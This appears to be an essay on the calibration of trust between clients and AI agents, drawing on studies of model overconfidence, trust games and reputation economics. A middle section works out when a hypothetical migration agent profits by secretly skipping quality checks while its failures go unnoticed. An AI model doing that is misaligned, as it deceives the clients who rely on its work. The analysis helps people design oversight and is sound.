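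| is trusted more than it trusts itself | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The agent that hides its doubt already knows the truth, so more testing would not change what it tells the client. Testing would help the overconfident agent, but appealing to its honesty would not. In the last row, the agent knows its limits and states them, but the client has seen it do well on small databases and mistakes the warning for modesty, an error only the client can correct.

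After a failure, a client that doesn't know whether the agent lied or was honest but overconfident may draw the wrong lesson. If the agent was overconfident and the client concludes that it lied, the client will lower its opinion of the agent's integrity without good reason.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence

People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Wishful thinking may contribute, but the pattern appears even without it if confidence responds less to difficulty than performance does. The migration agent is an extreme case because its S is 0.85 for every job, which makes it underconfident by 0.05 on small databases and overconfident by 0.35 on large ones.

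Michael and colleagues found the same effect in language models. In a preregistered study of 11 models, average confidence in the chosen answer was 88 percent and accuracy was 79 percent. The models were overconfident on logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6 percent, and mostly underconfident on easy science and reading questions. The study measured confidence in answers the models had just given, so it is only indirect evidence about forecasts made before the work.

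The study also varied difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. Models predicted the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and estimated the probability that the prediction would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probabilities came from official life tables. For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2 percent, while the true probability was 9.6 percent. Across all margins, the models marketed as reasoning models were nearly calibrated, with 53.5 percent confidence against a true 54.2 percent. The other models were overconfident, with 66.5 percent confidence against a true 52.8 percent.

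Software agents have to make a harder forecast, about work that takes many steps. Barkan and colleagues asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Overconfidence fell steadily as Claude models became more capable, but the other two families showed no such trend. Overconfidence also persisted with experience. In the contract experiment described earlier, the researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half, and after eight contracts every model still estimated its average chance of success on the next one at above 50 percent.

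Kaddour and colleagues used 100 larger programming tasks, which required changes to about four files on average. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) used unsolved problems instead. On 12 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of settling, and then worked on them until 1 September. The researchers excluded 13 that were already solved or badly formulated. In the table, a discrimination of 0.5 is no better than chance.

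| Study | Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Khaitan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts implied that it would settle about 54 of the 87 remaining conjectures, but it settled nine. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by answering 50 percent every time. Khaitan and colleagues report that it repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a full proof. It still settled a larger share of the conjectures it rated at 0.75 or higher (4 of 17) than of the others (5 of 70), though with so few successes, the size of that advantage is uncertain.

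Some of this overconfidence may come from letting the model choose the problems, which is a risk with any trustee that picks its own jobs. Suppose a trustee has an R of 0.50 on every job and estimates R as 0.30, 0.50 or 0.70 equally often, so its errors average zero. If it accepts only the jobs it rates at 0.70, it will still succeed at half of them and will therefore be overconfident by 0.20 on the work it does. The study included no conjectures that the model had rated below 0.50, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap comes from this selection.

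Small models also tend to attempt questions they cannot solve. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, found this tendency, before any special training, in models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that could either attempt a question or pass it to a stronger system. For three of the four Qwen3 models, the choices were so one-sided that the researchers could not compute one of their measures of how well a model distinguishes questions it can solve from those it cannot.

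These results don't show whether a model that ranks its tasks correctly has some access to its own strengths or simply recognises which tasks are hard for language models in general. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to separate these explanations with 20 models and six sets of questions. When one model predicted that it could answer a question and another predicted that it could not, they checked whether the confident model did better. After adjusting for the models' overall success rates, they found that it did hardly any better. On factual questions, the models mostly shared one sense of difficulty and differed in how readily they predicted success.

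In mathematics, an apparent exception, the reasoning models were attempting the problem while deciding whether they could solve it. The study asked only for a yes or no, which may have hidden more detailed self-knowledge. On three of the six sets, a simple statistical classifier applied to a model's reasoning about its confidence predicted success better than the model's final answer did, so the reasoning contained information that the answer did not use.

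If Moran and Whiting are right, a model's S is close to what a well-informed outsider would say about any similar model, so a client would gain little by asking several models. Kaddour and colleagues found that in 87 percent of cases, their three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct. A client that counts them as three independent opinions makes the same mistake as the client that heard about the same eight jobs three times.

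### Misjudging other agents' trust

Fewer studies have examined M, the trustee's estimate of how much others trust it, than S. The strongest evidence is still the finding by Campagna and colleagues that leaders were at best moderately accurate about how much their employees trusted them. Leaders are in a poor position to find out, because an employee who distrusts a manager has good reason to hide it. A client that depends on the migration agent may likewise stay polite until it has found a replacement.

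The trustee also sees a biased sample of clients. Suppose five potential clients have T of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.50, and each hires only if T is at least 0.80. The trustee meets the first three, whose average is 0.90, while the average for the whole market is 0.76. Even if it judges its current clients' trust perfectly, it will overestimate how much the next stranger who asks for a price trusts it. Conversely, when a client refuses to hire because it dislikes risk, the trustee may mistake that caution for distrust.

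An agent needs more than a careful record of its own performance to estimate how trustworthy people think it is. In the experiments that Gurney and colleagues analysed, the robot gave the same advice to everyone who worked with the same version of it, but people's ratings of its benevolence varied with their own success. If the robot had estimated their opinions from its advice alone, it would have assigned the same M to everyone who worked with that version. To do better, it would also have needed to track how each mission went for the person.

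Language models can make such estimates from conversation. But Mirsky and colleagues warn that success on tests of reasoning about other minds depends on how the tester words the task, and does not show that a model will reason well over a long interaction. A model may plausibly describe what a user thinks, then fail to revise that description when the user's behaviour contradicts it.

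## How the gap changes while the task is performed

A client's estimate of an agent's reliability usually changes during a job, and the reliability itself may change too. Relying on an agent can affect how well it works. As results come in, the client revises their trust, sometimes in the wrong direction, while the agent learns things about the job that the client cannot see.

### When reliance changes reliability

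Falcone and Castelfranchi (2004), in *Trust Dynamics*, argue that a trustor's reliance can change the trustee's real trustworthiness. Trust becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy if that trustworthiness rises, or a self-defeating strategy if it falls. How this happens depends on whether the trustee knows the trustor is relying on it.

A trustee that does not know it is being trusted cannot respond to the trust, but the trustor can still change the conditions of the work. For example, a migration agent copies a product catalogue every night for one client, and a second client starts using the copy without telling anyone. The second client's downloads slow the server, so the nightly copy fails more often and the client's trust, which was accurate at first, no longer is.

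If the trustee does know, its willingness can change too. The owner of the migration agent might configure it to give extra computing power to clients who say a lot depends on the job, so that open reliance raises R. The owner might also configure it to skip its final check for clients who never complain, in which case visible trust lowers R.

A trustor can allow for this before delegating by estimating the agent's chance of success given that it is trusted with the task, and given how the task is delegated. At the stakes used earlier, where a success gains 1 and a failure loses 4, delegation is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 80 percent. Suppose the agent succeeds at 75 percent of similar jobs, but the client expects 85 percent if it explains how much depends on this one. The client should then delegate only if it gives that explanation.

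### Why being trusted can help

Falcone and Miceli (2012), in *The complex relationship between trusting and being trustworthy*, identify three mental paths by which a trustor's trust can make a trustee more trustworthy. Pelligra (2006), in *Trust Responsiveness*, reviews many of the motives that philosophers and economists have proposed for such an effect. The economist Partha Dasgupta thought that people feel obligated by trust and so find it harder to betray. The philosopher Philip Pettit pointed to the desire for other people's good opinion. A trustor who visibly relies on someone reveals a good opinion of them, which the trustee can keep only by behaving well. Pettit also mentioned prudence, since a trustee may want the relationship to last, but ordinary self-interest already explains that.

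Bacharach and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disappointment that a trustee may want to avoid causing. The trustor may be disappointed with the outcome, which matters to a trustee who sympathises with the trustor. The trustor may also be disappointed with the trustee as a person, which matters more if the trustee respects the trustor. If the trustor would blame any failure on bad luck, failing would not harm the trustee's reputation, so only sympathy still gives the trustee a reason to try.

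Some trustors rely on a person in order to improve that person, which the philosopher H. J. N. Horsburgh called "therapeutic trust" in 1960. Pelligra's example is the bishop in *Les Misérables*, who vouches to the police for the man who stole his silver and lets the man keep it. This kind of trust weakens the earlier inference from delegation to T, because the trustor may rely on someone whose R it estimates to be quite low.

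### Why it can hurt

Trusted people often get more work. In *Uneasy Lies the Head That Bears the Trust*, Baer, Dhensa-Kahlon and colleagues (2015) studied 219 London bus drivers, whose supervisors asked them to mentor new colleagues, advise on routes or cover for absent drivers. The drivers first rated how much they felt their supervisor trusted them, a measure of M. Six weeks later they reported their pride, workload, worry about their reputation and emotional exhaustion. Their supervisors then rated their performance.

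Drivers who felt more trusted were prouder (a correlation of 0.36), but they also reported a heavier workload (0.17) and more worry about their reputation (0.20). Prouder drivers were less exhausted (−0.21), while those with a heavier workload or more worry were more exhausted (0.34 and 0.18). As a rough check, multiplying each factor's correlation with feeling trusted by its correlation with exhaustion gives −0.08 for pride, +0.06 for workload and +0.04 for worry, which nearly cancel out. Feeling trusted also had close to zero overall correlation with exhaustion (−0.04) and rated performance (0.07).

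The study doesn't support the idea that making employees feel trusted reliably improves their work. It is weaker evidence about R, though, because a supervisor's rating of a driver is closer to T. The workload route doesn't depend on human feelings. A migration agent that everyone trusts may receive more jobs than it can handle, and its R may fall as a result.

Withholding trust can also do harm. Lanaj, Kim and colleagues (2018) followed employees over three working weeks and found that perceiving mistrust on a given day increased their exhaustion, which led them to withdraw from colleagues. Bacharach and colleagues suggest that financial incentives may also backfire, because they show the trustee that the other side expects little of it. A penalty clause could therefore weaken a trustee's existing motivation even as it adds a new reason to try.

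### Experiments on trust responsiveness

Bacharach and colleagues call the effect of M on R "trust responsiveness". They tested for it in Oxford in 2001 with a game played by 40 trusters and 40 trustees. If the truster trusted and the trustee fulfilled that trust, each gained £3. If the trustee violated it, he gained £4.50 and the truster lost £3. The game had three versions, which differed only in what happened when the truster withheld trust. In the "gratuitous" version the trustee still received £3, so trusting him did him no favour. In the "kind" version he received nothing. In the "needy" version he received nothing and the truster lost £1.50.

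Before each round, the truster stated the probability that the trustee would fulfil. The trustee saw the average of what the *other* trusters in the session had stated, and guessed his own partner's figure. The average gave him evidence about trusters' confidence without giving his partner a reason to exaggerate. Both then chose at the same time, because a trustee who had seen the truster's choice could have inferred a high T from it. Each person played four rounds with different partners and learned no results between rounds, so nobody could build a reputation.

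| | Gratuitous | Kind | Needy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusters who trusted | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Trusters' average confidence (T) | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Trustees' average guess (M) | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Trustees who fulfilled (R) | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Average trust was about right in the first two games, but in the needy game it was 0.20 too low. Trustees who guessed a higher figure were also more likely to fulfil in two of the three games. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the fitted relations were

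kind: R = Φ(−0.80 + 1.32M)

needy: R = Φ(−0.80 + 2.17M).

In the kind and needy games, a trustee who thought his partner had no confidence in him fulfilled the trust with probability 0.21. If he thought his partner had full confidence in him, the probability was 0.70 in the kind game and 0.92 in the needy game. In the gratuitous game, his belief about his partner's confidence made no significant difference.

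Causation could run the other way, with people who already mean to fulfil assuming that others expect it of them. Bacharach and colleagues reply that this would produce the same relation between M and R in all three games, whereas the slopes differed. This is a good reply, but the kind and needy slopes were only just distinguishable (p = 0.05). Their final estimate also uses the trustee's own guess, not the report he received from outside, so it is weaker evidence of causation than a test that assigns M at random.

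The fitted curves make it harder to say what the right level of trust is. If a trustor in the needy game learns that 52 percent of trustees fulfil, raises her confidence to 0.52, and makes that known, the formula predicts a fulfilment rate of 0.63, so she still under-trusts. If M equals T, trust equals reliability only at about 0.85 in this game. In the kind game the two are equal at about 0.39, close to where the players already were. These figures extrapolate from a curve fitted to a small sample, but they show why a trustor facing a responsive trustee cannot simply measure R and match it.

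Bruni and Tufano (2017), in *The value of vulnerability*, tested trust in people who had just behaved badly. In Milan, 208 students played three games, each with a new partner. Both players had five tokens, and the experimenters tripled every token either player sent to the other. The trustor sent first, and a trustee who sent back fewer tokens than the trustor had sent counted as untrustworthy, as 56 of the 104 trustees did in the first game. In one treatment, later trustors learned how their partner had behaved in the first game, and the partner knew that the trustor had this information.

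For the third game, each trustee wrote down what he would return for every possible transfer. When the trustor sent all five tokens, previously untrustworthy trustees returned 3.29 on average if she knew their record and 2.25 if she did not. Their returns rose by 0.62 tokens for each token sent if she knew, and by 0.40 if she did not. Returns differed between the two treatments only for transfers of four or five tokens, and her knowledge had no effect on trustees with a good record.

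This evidence is weaker than it looks. Bruni and Tufano used one-tailed tests (p = 0.027 and 0.032), and neither difference would be significant at the 5 percent level in a two-tailed test. Their result was stronger when they adjusted for what each trustee had returned in the second game. But the trustors in that treatment already had the information by then, so the treatment may have changed the behaviour used in the adjustment. Two earlier experiments they discuss, by Malhotra and by Strassmair, found no significant effect of the trustor's risk on trustees.

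Both the Oxford and Milan results suggest that trustees care about the thinking behind an act of trust as well as the money it brings them, but the results seem to conflict on what trustees respond to. Trustees in Oxford behaved better when they thought the truster was confident in them, while those in Milan did so when the truster had reason to doubt them and took the risk anyway. A trustee who hates to disappoint people should respond to high expectations, while one who repays kindness should respond more to someone who gives a lot despite expecting little back.

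The conflict may only be apparent, because Bruni and Tufano did not measure beliefs. A trustee with a bad record who receives five tokens may conclude that the trustor thinks he has changed, in which case his M is high. The Oxford study is the better guide to M because it measured M. Neither task required any skill, so both experiments concern only the willingness part of R. If a trustee has an ability of 0.875 and a willingness of 0.80, his R is 0.70, and trust can raise it to at most 0.875 by increasing willingness alone.

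### Success, failure and their causes

Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that a trustor has to interpret a result before learning from it. They therefore reject the simple model in which every success raises trust and every failure lowers it. This need for interpretation is another reason not to treat trust as just a probability.

In the earlier example, half of all migration agents succeed at 90 percent of jobs and half at 50 percent. A client that cannot tell which kind it has hired starts with a T of 0.70. How the client should change T after one job depends on what it learns about that job, especially the cause of the outcome.

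| What the client learns | T afterwards |
|---|---|
| The job failed, with no sign of why | 0.57 |
| The job failed because of a power cut that would have stopped any agent | 0.70 |
| The job succeeded, but the database was so simple that any agent would have managed | 0.70 |
| All the records are in place, but only because the client restored the ones the agent had lost | 0.57 |
| The agent found that the database was damaged, stopped, and reported it | 0.84 |

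In the last row, 60 percent of good agents are assumed to stop and report the damage, compared with 10 percent of poor ones. Such a report gives the client good reason to trust the agent more, even though the migration wasn't completed. In the row above, the client should trust the agent less despite getting what it wanted. Both conclusions follow from the rules of probability when the client considers what caused the result as well as the result itself.

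A client that knows the cause of a failure also knows whether to find a more able agent, add a penalty clause or check its own files before the next job.

Failures are easy to attribute to the wrong cause. A client that already trusts an agent may be too ready to excuse each failure as bad luck, in which case T never falls to meet R. The agent can make the same mistake about itself by blaming every failure on its clients' messy data, which keeps S too high.

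### Failures that nobody notices

A client can only interpret the failures it notices. A migration that stops halfway is obvious, but a few hundred altered dates in old records may stay hidden for years.

Let v be the detection rate, the share of failures that the client notices, and assume it counts every other job as a success. A fraction 1 − R of all jobs fail, and the client notices v(1 − R). Over many jobs, its estimate therefore tends to

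T = 1 − v(1 − R),

and the remaining gap is

T − R = (1 − R) − v(1 − R) = (1 − v)(1 − R).

With R = 0.70 and v = 0.30, T settles at 0.91, which is 0.21 above R. The clients in the running example would have reached their T of 0.90 honestly if they had noticed one failure in three.

More experience does not correct the client's estimate when most failures go unnoticed. If the agent fails 30 of 100 jobs and the client notices only nine of those failures, the Beta formula gives a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The client is then almost certain that T is close to 0.90, although it is actually 0.70, and is less accurate than a newcomer who guessed 0.70 without any evidence.

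The formula has the same shape as the one for lenient ratings, with 1 − v in place of k, but here the client believes its own record. It can also put agents in the wrong order. An agent with an R of 0.90 whose failures are all obvious earns a T of 0.90. One with an R of 0.70 and a detection rate of 0.30 earns 0.91, so a client that goes by its own experience will prefer the worse agent. (This also gives a trustee an obvious incentive to let its failures go unnoticed.)

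The error grows if the client excuses some failures. If it blames circumstances for half of the failures it notices and leaves those jobs out of its count, then for 100 jobs it counts 91 apparent successes and 4.5 failures, and T rises to 0.95.

Discovering hidden failures can make trust fall suddenly. If an audit finds the 21 failures that the client missed, the Beta mean drops from 0.90 to 0.70. The client may well think that the agent has got worse, although its R has not changed.

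Unnoticed failures can mislead the agent too. If it learns about its failures only from complaints, and clients complain about every failure they notice, S will also drift to 0.91. Client and agent will then agree, and if the agent knows what its clients think, it will see no gap.

### Revising self-assessment during a task

A trustee can monitor the job and revise S before the client sees any result. For example, a migration agent might correctly start with S at 0.70 and run a consistency check halfway through. The check raises a warning in 50 percent of the jobs that will fail and in 10 percent of those that will succeed. By Bayes' theorem, S should fall to 0.32 after a warning and rise to 0.81 without one.

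Warnings come up in 22 percent of jobs, so the average S after the check is 0.22 × 0.32 + 0.78 × 0.81, which is still 0.70. When any agent starts out calibrated and updates correctly, its individual estimates spread out as evidence comes in, but their average should stay the same. If an agent's average confidence falls steadily over the course of its jobs, it was too high at the start.

The gap can also widen during a single job. A client with a T of 0.90 over-trusts the agent by 0.20 at the start. Once the warning appears, the client over-trusts the agent by 0.58 on this job, and only the agent knows that the gap has grown.

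Current AI agents seem to revise S poorly. Barkan and colleagues asked models for their confidence at each step of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of tasks that involve fixing real software. As they worked, most of the OpenAI models became modestly better at telling likely successes from likely failures, while the Claude models became worse at it and more overconfident.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a similar problem in long tasks where agents stated their confidence each time they used a tool. Average confidence was 77 percent halfway through, but only 31 percent of the attempts eventually succeeded. By the end, confidence had fallen to 65 percent, which closed only about a quarter of the gap. Early confidence was also a weak predictor of which attempts would fail.

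Even the agents' lower estimates of their chance of success were generally too high. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and success rate across bands of forecasts with similar stated confidence, was 0.46 halfway through the task and 0.34 at the end. Both figures match the difference between average confidence and the overall success rate. They would have been larger than that difference if underconfidence in some bands had offset overconfidence in others.

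Training can fix much of this. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers had an agent attempt simulated household tasks several times each. They scored the confidence it stated at every step against that attempt's final outcome, using a rule that rewards honest probabilities. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the agent's success rate.

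Most of the improvement came from the agent recognising, from its first step, which tasks it would fail. It still struggled to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, though there were some early signs of this ability in a second environment. So the training mainly improved the agent's initial estimate of whether it would succeed. That would help a client decide whether to hire the agent, but a client deciding whether to interrupt a job halfway needs the agent to notice that the current attempt is going wrong.

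*Critic Experience Bank* (2026) describes a method that needs no retraining. After each task, a language model labels each of the agent's actions as productive or unproductive. Before the agent takes a new action, a second model, the critic, retrieves similar past cases and uses them to estimate whether the action will help. The resulting confidence scores led to better decisions about which actions to carry out and more success in simulated tasks.

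However, a model assigns the labels in hindsight, and nobody checks them against the truth while the system is in use. If the model detects only 30 percent of the harmful actions and labels the rest as productive, the stored experience will contain the same error as the client's record of its migrations.

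## When closing the gap pays and when exploiting it pays

An agent that knows its clients trust it too much can improve its work until it deserves their trust. It can also tell them the truth and accept a lower price, or say nothing and keep taking their money. Which option pays best depends mainly on the cost of improving and how likely the clients are to find out.

### The over-trusted agent's choice

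A simple invented model shows how these factors combine. Clients expect the migration agent to succeed at 90 percent of its jobs. It succeeds at 70 percent, and it knows both figures. It could reach 90 percent by comparing all the records after each job, at an extra cost of c each time.

The agent earns p_H per task while clients trust it. If it exploits their trust by skipping the comparison, they find out with probability d on each task. Once they do, it earns only p_L per task and has no reason to spend c. The agent values income from the next task at δ times the same income now, where δ is between 0 and 1.

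Delivering what clients expect on every task is worth (p_H − c)/(1 − δ). The value V of exploiting them until they find out satisfies

V = p_H + δ[(1 − d)V + d × p_L/(1 − δ)].

Solving for V and comparing the two values shows that delivering pays if and only if

c ≤ δd(p_H − p_L)/(1 − δ + δd).

Let p_H = 10, p_L = 4 and δ = 0.95. An agent that skips the comparison fails at 30 percent of its jobs. If clients notice 30 percent of those failures and treat each one they notice as proof of exploitation, d is 0.09 and the limit on c is about 3.8. If they notice only 3 percent, d is 0.009 and the limit is about 0.9. An agent whose comparison costs 3 per task should therefore run it in the first case and skip it in the second. At d = 0 the limit is zero, so exploiting pays however little the comparison costs. (Clients can use the same inequality to work out how often they need to check.)

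The model assumes that clients never wrongly expose an honest agent. But even with the comparison, the agent fails at 10 percent of its jobs, and clients who notice 30 percent of those failures will wrongly accuse it on 3 percent of tasks. If e is this rate of wrongful exposure, the limit becomes

δ(d − e)(p_H − p_L)/(1 − δ + δd).

Honest work now protects the agent less, so it is worth less.

The model also assumes exposure is permanent. If an exposed agent regains trust with probability ρ per task, because clients forget or the agent returns under a new name, the denominator of each formula grows by δρ. The table gives the limits for d = 0.09.

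| Assumption | Highest c at which delivering pays |
|---|---|
| No wrongful exposure, permanent loss of trust | 3.8 |
| Wrongful exposure on 3 percent of tasks | 2.5 |
| Trust returns with probability 0.10 per task | 2.2 |
| Both changes | 1.5 |

Permanent punishment deters best, but it also punishes honest agents when clients make mistakes. At a wrongful exposure rate of 3 percent, an honest agent lasts about 33 tasks on average before its clients stop trusting it. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) describes a more forgiving arrangement, in which a bad outcome leads to a fixed number of periods of low prices and low effort before normal business resumes. This arrangement can still sustain high effort if the effort is not too burdensome for the agent.

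A known end date also weakens the incentive to deliver. With c = 3 and d = 0.09, an agent that expects its clients to trust it until the end should deliver until 11 tasks remain and exploit its clients on those 11, because too little future income is left to protect.

The agent can also tell clients the truth. Exploitation is worth as much to it as a steady income of p_H minus the limit on c, which is 6.2 per task at d = 0.09 and 9.1 at d = 0.009. If clients would pay 7 for a job from an agent they knew to be 70 percent reliable, the agent does better by telling the truth at d = 0.09 and by exploiting the gap at d = 0.009. An under-trusted agent's decision is simpler because it has no excess trust to exploit. At δ = 0.95, proof that immediately raises its pay by 1 per task is worth up to 20.

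### Knowing and unknowing exploitation

So far the agent has known R and T, but in practice it has only its estimates, S and M, and errors in either can change what it does. Suppose R is 0.70 and T and M are both 0.90, but S is 0.85. The agent sees 0.05 of excess trust and expects to fail at 15 percent of jobs. If clients notice 30 percent of failures, it estimates d at 0.045 and the limit on c at 2.8. Since c is 3, it exploits the gap. But the true d is 0.09 and the true limit is 3.8, so delivering would have earned it more, and the penalty would have deterred an agent with an accurate S.

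This is knowing exploitation, because M exceeds S and the agent carries on anyway. If S is also 0.90, the agent sees no gap and believes it already gives clients what they expect. It serves its clients just as badly, but exploits them unknowingly.

Larger penalties don't change the unknowing agent's behaviour. The agent believes the comparison would reveal nothing to fix, so it expects the same risk of exposure with or without the comparison. It therefore calculates d − e as zero, which makes the limit on c zero whether the penalty for exposure is 6 per task or 60.

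Penalties can still have an indirect effect. An agent with some doubt about S may pay for a test of its own work if the penalty for exposure is large enough. A bad agent also loses business when it is exposed, even if it never understands why. But an agent can stay overconfident despite experience, as language models did when Barkan and colleagues offered them coding contracts. And if clients punish deliberate deception more harshly than honest error, an agent may do better by not testing itself at all.

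### How reputation can keep a trustee honest

Economists have closely studied agents that knowingly exploit the gap. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm would keep its promises if no court enforced them and its managers placed no value on honesty. They assumed that consumers share information freely, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all future sales of high-quality goods. They also assumed that the firm could not return to the same industry under a new name.

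The threat of exposure keeps a firm honest only if its price is high enough above cost that the future profits at stake are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Under perfect competition, the price only covers the cost, so an honest firm has no profit to lose. Consumers who understand this will pay only for the minimum quality, so nobody supplies anything better.

A higher price also makes cheating more profitable, because the firm can sell as many poor-quality goods as possible before buyers find out. Klein and Leffler show that a price high enough to keep firms honest still exists under broad conditions. At a real interest rate of 5 percent, for example, such a price exists if a cheating firm cannot expand its output by more than 20 times what it would produce honestly.

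Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how price should rise with quality in such a market. His result matches the payoff model above. Let r = (1 − δ)/δ be the interest rate per task, and let p_L just cover the cost of minimum-quality work. Rearranging the condition on c gives the lowest price that keeps an agent honest:

p_H = p_L + c + rc/d.

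The first two terms cover the cost of good work, and rc/d is the premium. When buyers always discover the quality after one purchase, d is 1 and the premium is rc, as in Shapiro's basic model. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), an earlier version, also covers attributes such as safety features, which buyers may fail to judge even after a purchase. For these attributes, the premium has to rise as rc/d does.

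With p_L = 4, c = 3 and δ = 0.95, the required price is 7.2 at d = 1, 8.8 at d = 0.09 and 24.5 at d = 0.009. If the job is worth only 15 to the client, the client won't accept a price high enough to keep the agent honest at the lowest rate of exposure. We would therefore expect the most exploitation in markets where buyers can hardly judge the work.

In Shapiro's model, the premium only makes up for an honest seller's early losses. A new seller has to do good work at the minimum-quality price until it has a reputation. With d = 1, it loses c on its first job and then earns a premium of rc on each later one, and those premiums are together worth exactly c in present value. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, also found that because reputation rewards quality only after a delay, sellers who set their quality once and for all choose a lower quality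 than they would if buyers were fully informed.

### Why a very good reputation can weaken the incentive

In the payoff model, one discovery ends the client's trust, but real failures are usually more ambiguous, and a trusting client tends to excuse them. In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, Mailath and Samuelson (2001) modeled this problem with competent firms, which can choose high or low effort, and inept firms, which can only make a low effort. Customers see only noisy signals of effort, so a competent firm works hard to show that it is not inept.

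Suppose a competent migration agent has a 90 percent chance of success if it makes an effort, and any agent has a 50 percent chance if it doesn't. The table shows T after one more job if the client assumes that competent agents make the effort.

| Client's belief that the agent is competent | T after a success | T after a failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.757 | 0.567 | 0.190 |
| 0.99 | 0.898 | 0.881 | 0.017 |
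| 0.999 | 0.8998 | 0.8980 | 0.002 |

If the agent's pay depends on T, the outcome of a job matters about a hundred times less in the last row than in the first. The better the agent has convinced its clients, the less it gains from effort.

Clients can anticipate this, and the incentive may then disappear. Mailath and Samuelson's survey shows why for a case in which success is as likely with effort as failure is without it. A success and a failure then cancel out, so the clients' belief moves up and down between fixed levels. At any level where clients expect no effort, they learn nothing about the agent's type from results, so their belief stays there and the agent earns the lowest price from then on.

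An agent that makes an effort on one rung must therefore also make an effort on the next rung up, because otherwise success would only lead to the lowest price. The same reasoning applies to every higher rung. But near the top of the ladder, results hardly affect the belief, so effort isn't worth making there. The only consistent outcome is that the agent never makes an effort.

This argument assumes that clients respond only to their current belief about the agent's type. If they could agree to punish every bad result with a period of low prices, they could get sustained effort even from an agent they knew to be competent. Mailath and Samuelson defend the assumption for large groups of clients who each see only their own results and cannot coordinate. The assumption is less convincing for clients that pool their records, as software agents easily could.

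Permanent doubt also restores the incentive. If a new owner of unknown competence may have quietly taken over the firm, customers can never be completely sure it is competent, and a competent firm can keep proving itself as long as the effort required is small enough. Suppose the migration agent has a 5 percent chance of changing owners this way on each task, and half of all new owners are competent. The clients' belief that the agent is competent can then never rise above 0.975, and even there, one result changes T by about 0.04. Some doubt can therefore help a competent agent, because it gives clients a reason to believe that the agent will keep trying.

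The sale of reputations makes matters worse for clients. Mailath and Samuelson found that competent firms are most likely to buy an average reputation, which they hope to improve, while inept firms do better by buying either a low reputation or a high one that they then use up. A highly trusted name may therefore go to the buyer least able to live up to it.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved a more general limit. Their long-lived player is either a committed type, which always behaves the same way (honestly, for example), or a normal type, which maximises its own payoff. A series of short-lived players sees only noisy signs of what it does. If the committed behaviour is not in the normal type's interest in a single round, the short-lived players almost certainly learn eventually that a normal player is not committed.

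When the other players are nearly sure they face a committed type, one bad sign hardly changes their minds, so a normal type loses almost nothing by lapsing once. But it then has reason to lapse again, and many small lapses eventually reveal it. Cripps and colleagues stress that this depends on imperfect monitoring. If the other players could see every action, the first lapse would reveal the normal type and could trigger a punishment, so a reputation could last for ever.

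The result is consistent with earlier work by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, although the two seem to conflict. Fudenberg and Levine showed that a sufficiently patient player can expect to earn nearly as much as if it could bind itself to the committed behaviour. This concerns average income as calculated at the start, so a patient player can earn well for a long time and still lose its reputation eventually, too late to change that average much. The loss matters a great deal to the clients who arrive then, and Cripps and colleagues point out that short-lived players may care about their place in the queue.

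Concern for reputation can also make service worse. Mailath and Samuelson's survey describes a model by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki in which a firm and its customers want the same thing, but only the firm can diagnose what each customer needs. For example, if patients suspect that some surgeons operate on everybody, an honest surgeon may decline to perform a necessary operation to avoid looking like one of them. Patients who expect this have little reason to see a surgeon.

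### Trustees who deliver without a reputation to protect

The theories above assume that trustees care only about their own payoffs. In *Trustworthy by Convention*, Bigoni, Bortolotti and colleagues (2012) measured how much a selfish reason adds to people's other motives. In their collective trust game, one trustor faces two trustees. If she keeps her money, all three earn 20 tokens. If she sends it, each trustee chooses separately whether to retain or return. If both retain, they earn 48 each and she gets nothing. If at least one returns, she earns 36 and any trustee who returned earns 30.

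The two versions of the game differ only in what a trustee earns if he retains while the other trustee returns. In the baseline version he earns 30, so he never earns less by retaining. In the coordination version he earns 20, so even a selfish trustee should return if he thinks the other is more than 9/14 (about 64 percent) likely to return.

In the experiment, 174 people in Bologna played 30 rounds in changing groups. In some sessions people decided whether to send the money, and in others a computer decided at random, so trustees had nobody to reward for trusting them. The table shows how often trustees returned money.

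| Who decided to send | Baseline | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 36% | 62% |
| A random draw | 12% | 50% |

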